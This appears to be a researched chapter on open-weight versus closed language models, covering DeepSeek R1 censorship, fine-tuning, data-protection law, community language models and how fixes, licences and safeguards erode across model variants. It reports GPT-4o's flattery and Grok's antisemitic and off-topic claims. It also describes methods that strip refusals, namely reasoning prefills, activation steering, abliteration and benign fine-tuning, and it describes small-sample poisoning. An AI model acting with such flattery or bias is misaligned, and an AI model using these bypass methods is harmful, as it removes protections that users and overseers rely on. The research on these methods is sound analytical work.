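Companies have often changed their models faster when publicly embarrassed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for all ChatGPT users within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model had become absurdly flattering.

The following month Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It promised stricter checks and published Grok's prompts so outsiders could see changes.

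The published prompts helped somewhat two months later, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Readers could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and the company deleted the line. But xAI investigated and blamed other instructions, which an update to the software around the model had activated. Outsiders couldn't check this explanation or confirm that Grok was using the published prompt. Publishing the weights would not have solved this, because by xAI's account the fault lay outside the model.

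### Removing censorship from DeepSeek R1

If the developer won't change an open-weight model, other people can. The best-documented attempt to do this involved DeepSeek's R1, which avoids questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the status of Taiwan.

At first it wasn't clear whether DeepSeek had trained the censorship into R1 or put a filter around its own chatbot. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reported in February that the censorship seemed to disappear when people ran the model on their own machines. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that it remained. They collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored even when run privately but that other companies' models did not treat as harmful. In 97% of cases R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China, and in the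 rest it refused outright.

R1 still had much of the missing information. When Naseh and colleagues started its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking", repeated if necessary, it answered 98% of the questions. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sensitive terms often appeared in R1's written reasoning but not in its final answer.

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, traced the behaviour inside smaller models distilled from R1. Their method averages a model's internal numbers over prompts that set off a behaviour and, separately, over prompts that don't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and pushing the numbers the opposite way weakens the behaviour. They found a direction for skipping the reasoning and used it to remove the censorship. The same method also weakens ordinary safeguards. On one set of harmful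 requests, it cut the average probability of refusal by Google's Gemma 7B from 94% to 2%.

The search company Perplexity made a more lasting change by retraining R1. It identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. It then trained R1 further on factual answers and published the new weights as R1 1776. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the company tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples, with both human and AI judges.

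Naseh and colleagues ran their questions through R1 1776 and several other models:

| Model | Share of the 10,030 questions it censored |
|---|---|
| R1, run privately | 100% (they chose the questions for this reason) |
| R1, made to reason first | 2.1% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general model that contributed to R1's training | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
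| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba | 0.1% |

Few people can run the full R1, so the low figures for the distilled models may explain the early report that censorship disappeared when people ran the model at home. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest distilled model refused a range of topics sensitive to the Chinese government. The two teams used different questions, and small differences in setup may affect whether the model reasons before it answers.

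Running a private copy of a model can help show where its restrictions come from. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B themselves, it censored almost nothing, but the version on its official website was much stricter. The restrictions therefore came largely from the hosted service rather than the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders can't make this distinction for a closed model.

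### What tests found in R1 1776

R1 1776 answered every question, but not always correctly. Naseh and colleagues had two AI judges compare its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, which they made reason before answering. GPT-4.1 rated the original as more accurate 58% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen and a co-author of Charter 08, a democracy manifesto he had only signed. The percentages reflect the AI judges' preferences rather than a count of errors, and Naseh and colleagues were comparing a rival's model with their own method. Still, the results suggest that a model can become more willing to answer without becoming more reliable.

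Compressing the model also brought back some of the censorship. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 at its normal precision and compressed to eight bits per weight. The compressed copy refused ten groups of topics that the normal one discussed freely. Perplexity had checked the normal version but was serving the compressed one through its API. Open weights let outsiders compare the two copies and find the fault Perplexity had missed, and the company fixed it by 8 April 2025.

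Removing refusals doesn't necessarily remove political bias. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two newer models with "abliterated" copies, in which hobbyists had removed the internal direction that produces refusals. Ko scored the models on Taiwan from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taipei's. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt scored +0.57 in English and +0.58 in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, but only +0.05 in the simplified characters used in mainland China. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 91% in simplified characters and 6% in traditional ones. Abliteration moved its scores by 0.06 at most. Ko used heavily compressed copies, so the full models may behave differently. Still, someone who downloads an "uncensored" model could easily miss a bias like this.

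People can also add censorship to a model with only a few training examples. When Naseh and colleagues put 30 censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples, the model trained on it censored 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in mathematics and science barely changed, so ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed the censorship.

### When somebody else chooses the model

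R1 1776 helped people who could choose to use it, but DeepSeek still decided which answers people saw in its own app. Perplexity's users depended on Perplexity's choice of 300 topics and its idea of a factual answer.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished in 1970 between exit, or leaving an organisation that serves you badly, and voice, or complaining in the hope of improving it. A fork such as R1 1776 offers exit, but the benefit applicant can't use it because the city chooses the model that handles her claim. Even if the tenants' association built a fair version, the city could keep using the old one.

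The association's version might still give it more influence. Suppose it fine-tunes the city's open-weight model and halves the number of false fraud flags without missing more real fraud. The city could no longer say that the errors are unavoidable, and it could install the new version on the machines it already has. With a closed model, the association could suggest a better prompt or a different product, but it could test changes to the model itself only if the developer offered fine-tuning. In either case, it would need the city's records of past claims to prove the improvement.

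A fork is therefore most useful to those who choose their own tools, such as a newspaper, a university, or the association when it helps applicants write appeals. People affected by a model that someone else chose need a right of appeal or a city council willing to consider their complaints.

### Correcting and erasing personal data

A false or private statement about a person is a harder case, because that person may want it removed from every copy. The GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, erased. Applying those rights to a model is difficult even for the company that controls it. When a public figure complained in 2024 that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the fact inside the model. It could only block all information about him, according to noyb, the Austrian privacy group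 that took up his case.

A closed provider can at least apply such a filter for all its users, and a court can order it to. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop Grok from repeating a false claim that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money. The case concerned reputation rather than data protection, but the order similarly required one company to change one service.

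Whether a model's weights contain personal data is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, was more cautious later that year. Its Opinion 28/2024 said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data, and that regulators have to judge this case by case. If a developer broke the law in training a model, a regulator could order it to delete the data or even the model. An organisation that uses somebody else's model should also check whether the developer trained it lawfully, so a city that downloads a model couldn't rely only on its being publicly available.

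An order for the developer to delete the model would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. The GDPR requires a company that has made personal data public to take reasonable steps to tell other organisations about an erasure request, but a developer rarely knows who has its weights. The person seeking erasure would have to find each organisation that uses a copy and make a separate request. The GDPR does not apply to someone who runs the model at home for purely personal purposes.

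The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that whether coded records count as personal data can depend on whether the organisation holding them can identify the people in them. The case was not about AI, but by the same reasoning a model's weights might be personal data when held by the developer but not when held by someone who downloaded them.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order did not stop people in Italy from downloading R1 and running it themselves. Running it locally kept their conversations from going to DeepSeek, which dealt with the authority's main concern, but any personal information the model had memorised remained in the weights.

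Someone who holds the weights can try to remove a fact by further training, which researchers call unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models trained to forget some texts still kept about 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and that compressing them to four bits per weight raised this to 83%. As with R1 1776, a test of the full-precision version would have missed what the compressed one could still produce.

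Open weights make it easier for people to prove that a model has memorised their details, since the calculation that shows it has memorised a book also works for a phone number or address. But the developer has to look for such details before it publishes the weights, while it can still delete the records and retrain the model.

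## What communities gain and pay when they adapt a model themselves

A community that can't get a developer to change a model may train its own version, as Perplexity did with R1 to get answers about Tiananmen. Communities usually want something more ordinary, such as good Tamil or accurate answers about local benefit rules. The training run can cost very little. Collecting examples and checking results costs much more, and the community has to repeat part of the work whenever it switches to a better base model as its starting point.

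### How fine-tuning changes a model

Suppose the tenants' association wants a model that sorts benefit applications fairly, both to check members' forms and to show the city a better alternative. It could fine-tune a small open-weight model like this:

1. The association collects past applications, adds the decision that an experienced adviser thinks correct, and sets some aside for testing.
2. The software runs the model on an application and reads off its probabilities for the next token. Say they are 67% for "paid", 24% for "returned" and 9% for "investigated", and the right answer is "returned".
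3. The software measures the error, or loss, as −ln(p), where p is the probability of the right answer. Here the loss is −ln(0.245), or 1.41. It would be zero if the model had been certain of "returned".
4. The software calculates how the loss depends on each score. For a wrong answer, the slope is the answer's probability. For the right one, it is the probability minus 1. The loss therefore falls if "returned" goes up by 0.76 while "paid" goes down by 0.67 and "investigated" by 0.09.
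5. The software traces these slopes back through the layers and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. If one step moved the scores by exactly the amounts above, the probabilities would become 36%, 55% and 9%. Real steps are much smaller and average over several examples.
6. After a few passes through the examples, the association tries the model on the applications it set aside. If the model keeps improving on the training examples but gets worse on the others, it has started to memorise.

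Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Training a model with eight billion weights on 5,000 applications of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data, therefore takes about 720 quadrillion operations. An H100 chip can do this in about half an hour, which costs less than $2 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Preparing the examples takes more than 400 hours if an adviser spends five minutes on each application.

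The examples also determine what the model learns. If the association used the city's past decisions instead of an adviser's, the model would learn the city's mistakes along with its rules. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before, and even harmless examples can weaken its safeguards.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning needs memory for each weight and for the correction to it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them:

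W′ = W + BA

W is one of the model's matrices, or grids of weights. If it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they hold 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix the same size as W, but each of its rows is a mixture of A's 16 rows. The number 16 is the *rank*. A low rank limits how much the model can change, which matters little if the association only wants it to learn a new form.

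In 2024 Hugging Face estimated that fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B takes 60 GB of memory, LoRA takes 16 GB, and LoRA on a compressed copy takes 6 GB. A home gaming computer has enough memory for the last of these. The weights that LoRA adds to a model are called an *adapter*. A rank-16 adapter for all the main matrices of this model has about 42 million weights and fits in an 84 MB file. The association could email other tenants' groups a link to the adapter, but it works only with the base model it was trained on.

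LoRA is less suitable for teaching a model a lot of new material. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with LoRA usually learned less about programming and mathematics than fully fine-tuned models, though they also forgot less of what they already knew. Projects that teach a model a new language therefore tend to train all the weights.

### Fine-tuning through a developer's service

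With a developer's fine-tuning service, customers don't have to rent chips or install software. But the developer keeps the new weights, so customers can't inspect them or move them to another host.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used the service lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027, but can keep using their existing models until OpenAI retires the base model. On 23 October 2026, for example, OpenAI removed fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a model from April 2025, so nobody could have used one for much more than 18 months. OpenAI suggested replacing them with newer base models, which lacked the customers' training.

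Other closed developers have offered fine-tuning mostly through large cloud platforms. In 2024 Anthropic let customers of Amazon's cloud fine-tune one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. Google dropped fine-tuning from its simpler developer interface in 2025 but kept it for cloud customers. Tinker, a service Thinking Machines introduced in 2025, instead fine-tunes open-weight models and lets customers download the result, so they can own the adapted model without running the training themselves.

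### SEA-LION and the languages of Southeast Asia

SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a national research programme. The team built the third version from two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B (Ng, Nguyen and colleagues, *SEA-LION*, 2025).

The team first trained each model on 200 billion tokens of ordinary text and code, 55% of it in Southeast Asian languages. They included English text to preserve the models' English. This stage, called *continued pre-training*, still damaged the Llama model's ability to follow instructions. The team then used 16.8 million pairs of instructions and answers to restore that ability and extend it to the region's languages. Finally, they merged the result with other variants by combining their weights, which restored more of the abilities the models had lost.

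| Model | Southeast Asian languages, average | Tamil | English tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.48 | 15.40 | 27.88 |
| SEA-LION version | 61.84 | 43.61 | 30.39 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.33 | 52.28 | 28.86 |
| SEA-LION version | 69.35 | 58.82 | 35.43 |

The gain was largest where the base model was weakest. Llama 3.1 8B could barely handle Tamil at first, and its Tamil score nearly tripled. Neither model got worse in English on average.

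AI Singapore develops both the models and SEA-HELM, the test that produced the scores for the region, so the team knew what the models would be tested on. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) explains that native speakers help plan and build the datasets and that the prompts are in the language under test, which are both strengths. But an independent test would be better evidence of how well the models serve people who speak these languages.

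A closed model from the same period scored about as well. *SEA-HELM* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 an average of 68.9 across five languages, including Filipino. Ng and colleagues covered four, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They suggest that SEA-LION, which is small enough to run on a gaming computer, roughly matched a leading closed model on this kind of test, though it may not have been as good at other tasks.

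Ng and colleagues trained the Llama version for about six days and the Gemma version for ten, on the equivalent of 64 H100 chips. With the later stages, that comes to about 10,200 and 16,700 chip-hours, which would cost about $31,000 and $50,000 at $3 an hour, not counting any failed attempts. The wider programme covers SEA-LION and a second family of models, including research and training for AI specialists, and costs S$70 million, according to *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a Singaporean minister, also said that SEA-LION is not a frontier model.

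AI Singapore has changed its base model repeatedly:

| SEA-LION version | Base models |
|---|---|
| 1 (2023) | None: AI Singapore trained it from scratch |
| 2 (2024) | Llama 3 |
| 3 (2024) | Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 |
| 4 (2025 onwards) | Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Apertus |
| 4.5 (May 2026) | Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4 |

AI Singapore adopted Alibaba's Qwen but also kept building on Google's Gemma, so TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) is only partly right to present the fourth version as a move from an American base to a Chinese one. AI Singapore trained the Qwen version on another 100 billion tokens of regional text, and it ranked first on SEA-HELM among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters.

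The SEA-LION team has also relied on models other than its base models. It used larger Gemma and Qwen models to write five million of the instruction pairs for version 3, and merged in variants that other groups had published. Montalan (2026), who works on the project, reports that the team used distillation from stronger models to improve version 4.5's fluency in the region's languages and cultures. Evidently, some general models can now help improve SEA-LION in its own speciality.

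Building on a fully open base would let outsiders trace more of what the model learned. AI Singapore has published a version based on Apertus, but its *SEA-LION v4* collection on Hugging Face lists 296 downloads for that version, against 2,920 for one of the Qwen versions. *OpenSeal* (2026) tries a cheaper way to make a fully open model for the region, using parallel texts, which give the same content in two languages.

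### Bulgarian, Ugandan languages and Swahili

Bulgaria's INSAIT institute built its first BgGPT model on Mistral's weights in early 2024 and switched to Gemma 2 later that year. It trained the new version on more than 100 billion tokens of Bulgarian and English. INSAIT reported that the largest version was about as good at Bulgarian conversation as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, which were among the best closed models at the time. But GPT-4o judged the conversations, and AI judges can favor a familiar style.

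Languages with fewer speakers may gain more from local adaptation. In 2025, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, released its Sunflower models, which are based on Alibaba's Qwen 3 and cover 31 Ugandan languages. Sunbird reported that they translate most of these languages more accurately than leading closed models. Large developers tend to start with the most widely spoken languages, so a local group can still do better on others by collecting texts those developers never looked for.

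Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Kenya, runs PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. In 2023 it trained Llama 2 7B on about 320 million tokens of Swahili to make UlizaLlama, which helps answer the women's questions. GPT-4, the best closed model of the time, was much stronger. OpenAI reported that it scored 78.5% on a general knowledge exam translated into Swahili, while Llama 2 7B scored about 45% on the English original. With an open-weight model, though, Jacaranda could keep sensitive messages on machines it controlled and avoid paying a developer for every answer.

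Another Kenyan health provider, Penda Health, used GPT-4o without fine-tuning to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. A 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in a good result, but the study measured what happened in clinics, which is more useful to a health service than an exam score. A clinic that can afford a closed model and can legally send it patient data may not need to adapt a model itself.

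### Iceland's partnership with OpenAI

Iceland tried to improve a closed model by working with its developer. In 2022 Iceland's president led a delegation to OpenAI, which agreed to make Icelandic a test case for GPT-4. The Icelandic language technology company Miðeind had already tried to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 examples, with disappointing results. For GPT-4, 40 volunteers wrote prompts and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings in training.

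When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it still made grammatical mistakes in Icelandic, but it scored 76.5% on an Icelandic translation of the same knowledge exam, against 85.5% in English. Closed models also led the Icelandic ranking that Miðeind started publishing in 2024. For a country with fewer than 400,000 people, this was a cheap way to get a strong model that works in the national language, and anyone who used GPT-4 benefited.

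Iceland has no copy of GPT-4, which its volunteers helped to train, and OpenAI withdrew the last standard version from its API on 23 October 2026. OpenAI may have carried the Icelandic training over to later models, but that was the company's choice. Few other small language communities can send a president to ask for help, and neither can a tenants' association.

### When openness looks like extraction

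Some communities object to giving their data to anyone, including developers who publish their weights. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, is the best-known example. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language.

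Te Hiku refused to release the recordings as open data. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship, Te Hiku is the guardian of the data, not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the recordings needs permission, and the use has to benefit Māori. Te Hiku's reasoning is that New Zealand's colonial government suppressed the Māori language for generations, and outside companies shouldn't be able to take it and sell it back to the people who kept it alive.

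In 2022 OpenAI published the weights of Whisper, a speech recognition model trained partly on 1,381 hours of te reo Māori that OpenAI had collected from the web. Te Hiku's staff called this colonisation. Māori could download Whisper for free, but so could any company that wanted to sell Māori speech technology. An open licence on the model doesn't resolve the complaint that nobody had asked Māori for permission to use the data.

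African researchers and lawyers have written licences that try to share the benefits. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which a law laboratory at the University of Pretoria helped develop, lets users in developing countries use data on generous terms but expects users in rich countries to give something back. The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, offers African organisations easier terms than it offers companies from elsewhere, whose payments help fund more data collection. Lelapa first applied it to recordings of isiXhosa.

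These terms conflict with open source principles, which forbid discrimination between users. They can also make data harder to combine, since a project that uses ten datasets might have to meet ten sets of conditions. And a small organisation would struggle to prove that a foreign developer had trained on its recordings. Still, a language group that publishes everything without conditions gives up its only bargaining power, and the companies with the most AI chips are best placed to profit.

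Open weights let a community adapt an AI model without sharing its data. Te Hiku or a similar group can download a model, train an adapter on its own machines, and keep both its recordings and the adapter private. Iceland's approach would require the group to trust the developer with its volunteers' work. If the group publishes the adapted weights, it can no longer control who uses them, and others may be able to extract some of the training data.

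### Who adapts open models

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit community for people who run and modify models themselves. They gathered posts from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to group them by topic, and closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments.

Control was a common motive. One member complained that unannounced changes to an API had broken their work, and another needed to keep therapy patients' information private. Some wanted models without the usual restrictions so they could write horror stories or do erotic role-play. Cost mattered too. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 through the cheapest API.

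Running a model locally can also cost more. Another member worked out that a new Apple computer would have to run at its limit for six years to break even with using OpenAI's models. People also struggled with scattered, complicated software. Some found that open models covered fewer languages and cultures than closed ones, a weakness that projects like SEA-LION set out to correct.

Members of r/LocalLLaMA overcame some of these problems by sharing the work. One published a fine-tuned model called WizardVicunaLM but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Others donated computing power, trained versions with up to 30 billion parameters and compressed them to run on home computers. A tenants' association could get similar help, but it would need to find volunteers who care about benefit applications as much as r/LocalLLaMA's members care about chatbots.

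The study describes enthusiasts and professionals who were interested enough to join the discussions, so it can't show how common these motives are among community organisations. It also ends in early 2025, and both the models and the software have improved since. But the deterrents are probably worse for people who never joined. Most participants commented only once, and a small core wrote much of the discussion.

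### Depending on the next release

Almost every community model depends on a company that chose to publish a base model. Consensus Drift's newsletter article *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* gives figures up to January 2026 for government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its writer co-authored an index of these projects. Of 40 language model projects that disclosed their method, 17 trained from scratch, 19 adapted an existing model and four did both. The 23 that adapted models named 36 base models in total. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for seven, Gemma for six and Qwen for five.

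Qwen's share of new fine-tuned models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to ATOM Project figures cited in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Decisions made in Beijing and at Alibaba therefore matter to people who have never dealt with either.

Companies can stop publishing weights for their own reasons. Meta judged the first version of its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release, though it later planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Consensus Drift reports that Alibaba has also signalled a more closed approach. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* reports that some Chinese developers had started to keep their newest weights private by April 2026. One explanation was that they couldn't afford to train expensive models and give them away.

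The Chinese government may also restrict model releases. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss options for limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including a ban on public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect a tiered system in which developers could freely release basic models, the government would review the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

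On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through APIs, websites and apps, or technology that is already public, and that it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to a model while needing permission to publish its weights, the opposite of what a community that wants to adapt models would choose.

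Introducing its October commentary, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026) had already predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) takes the milder view that Beijing is not shutting off the supply but is making clear that it can. Events so far fit this view, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the government was still consulting on the draft.

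The controls may also not cover most of the models that communities use. China Money Network's *China's Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that they could apply to models with at least two trillion parameters or certain leading capabilities. If that is right, Kimi K3 is above the parameter threshold, but the Qwen model behind SEA-LION 4.5 is far below it, with 27 billion. A hospital that wants to run the largest open-weight model therefore has more reason to worry than a language project that adapts a smaller one.

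Even if open-weight releases stopped completely, people would keep the copies they already have, whereas the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took away its users' access. But a downloaded model does not update itself to reflect new laws or match newer models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europeans who adopt Chinese open-weight models uncritically would exchange one dependency for another.

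A community can reduce the risk by choosing a base that several other models could replace, and by keeping its training data and tests in good order. An adapter won't work on a new base, but the community can use the same examples to train another. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing models, the association could still use its 5,000 applications to train an American, French or Swiss one for another couple of dollars.

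### Free weights and paid cloud services

Some critics think companies give weights away to sell related services. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, compares Chinese open-weight models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that China once supplied to developing countries. In this account, the free model attracts customers, who then buy the much more expensive chips, data centres and software needed to use it. Malaysia describes Chinese open-weight models as something it can control, but that control might not extend to the machines that run them.

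American companies have similar incentives. Google Cloud supplied the training system for SEA-LION's Gemma 3 version, as Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes. Alibaba Cloud gave technical support for the Qwen version and publicised its success in *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM* (2025). Many members of r/LocalLLaMA understood these motives and didn't mind them, as long as the companies kept publishing useful models.

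This criticism applies most to the largest models, which few customers can run on their own machines, and less to small ones. Google DeepMind says that the Gemma 3 version of SEA-LION runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, and ranked it fourth of 55 models on SEA-HELM. AI Singapore has also avoided being tied to one supplier. It trained version 3 on Amazon's cloud, used Google's for part of version 4 and worked with Alibaba on another part. Switching took public money and a team with the skill to start again on a different system. A small organisation that has built everything around one host's tools may find it much harder to leave, even if it is allowed to take the weights.

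## What happens to fixes and safeguards when a model has many variants

People who adapt an open-weight model often publish the result, and others adapt it again. Each version has its own maintainer, so nobody can correct them all at once. Each round of changes can also weaken the safeguards that the original developer trained into the model.

### One flaw in a growing family

Suppose the tenants' association fine-tunes a base model on benefit forms and posts the result online. A hobbyist compresses it to run on a laptop, and someone else merges it with a Tamil model by combining the two sets of weights. All three models are variants of the same base.

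Real families can be much larger. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of them, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 recorded variants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from the base: 13 compressed copies and five fine-tuned versions, only two of which had variants of their own. Some families were nearly 40 generations deep, but according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only 7% of downloads go to models two or more generations from the base.

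Suppose the base model misreads dates written day first, taking 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April, so some benefit applications look late. The developer of a closed model can correct this once and release the new version through its API. Customers who choose to stay on an older version get the correction only when they switch, but the developer can make them switch by retiring that version.

The developer of an open-weight model can only publish corrected weights next to the old ones. The association has to notice them, repeat its fine-tuning on the new base and test the result. The hobbyist then has to compress the association's new version, and the third person has to redo the merge. Tse and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees any of them will do so.

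A fix to a base model can reach a smaller share of its variants with each generation. Suppose a base model has ten direct variants, each of those has ten variants, and each of those has ten more. All of them misread dates until the base model is fixed. Maintainers can get the fix only from the model directly above theirs, and half of those who can get it adopt it. The fix then reaches five of the ten models in the first generation, 25 of the 100 in the second and 125 of the 1,000 in the third, so 955 of the 1,110 variants still misread dates.

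In real model families, some variants are used much more widely than others, so if the maintainer of one popular variant adopts the fix, that may protect more people than fixing hundreds of obscure ones. Old variants also fall out of use. Lee and colleagues review earlier research which found that users of open models switch quickly when a better one appears. This helps a city less, because it may keep a model for years if its staff have already tested it.

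A keeper can sometimes apply a fix without waiting for anyone else, by adding the difference between the corrected base and the old one to the variant's weights:

W_new = W_variant + (W_fixed − W_base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the old base, 0.47 in the corrected base and 0.56 in the variant, subtracting the same 0.03 from the variant's weight gives 0.53. This takes seconds and needs no training data. But the association may have changed the same weights when it trained the variant for its own purposes, so it would still need to check that the new version reads both dates and benefit forms correctly.

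### Licence terms that disappear

Researchers have measured how licence terms pass from one model version to the next in more detail than they have measured how fixes do. Licence terms often disappear even though copying them takes no skill, which suggests that fixes requiring retraining may often be lost too. The comparison isn't exact, because someone who maintains a variant may drop an inconvenient licence but would usually welcome a fix.

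Some licences, including the one for early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, forbid using the model for fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. A city that wants to use a model to sort benefit applications should know whether the base model's licence includes this restriction.

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to a less restrictive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a variant to pass on its terms too, but people who replaced it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement.

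Terms that restrict harmful uses disappear much faster. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, started from 1,916 models with such terms and followed 133,812 of their descendants on Hugging Face. The share that still visibly carried the terms roughly followed this curve, where h is the number of steps from the original:

share = 0.5^(h / 1.31)

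That gives 59% after one step and 20% after three. The two results are compatible because most licences on the site already allow nearly any use, which leaves little reason to change them. By the seventh generation, only 9% of models had enough public information to show which terms applied. The original terms may still be legally binding, but a city official reading the model's page wouldn't find them.

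More terms disappear when programmers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, while every type of restrictive licence survived less than 7%. The licence of StarCoder, a model for writing code, restricts some uses, but 314 of the 321 applications built on StarCoder with a known licence had dropped its licence. The study covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and concentrates on popular ones. A larger audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 35.5% of steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

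Variants also tend to have less documentation. Most models on Hugging Face have a model card, a page that describes their uses, tests and risks. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of variants had cards with wording that suggests software wrote them. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 7,902 projects on the site and found that the top performers on its largest leaderboard did less to document risks.

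### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Some people deliberately remove a model's safeguards and share the modified version for others to use. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards even when nobody intends it to.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its safeguards. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, and then sent them harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Keeping GPT-3.5's weights private did not prevent the problem, because the researchers could fine-tune it through OpenAI's own service.

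Later studies used data closer to what an organisation might have. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, researchers trained open models with up to eight billion parameters on 5,000 real exchanges between customers and a booking service. On average, the models firmly refused 42.6% of harmful requests before this training and less than 10% after it. The damage was worst when the messages contained personal information, which should worry the association because benefit applications contain a lot of it.

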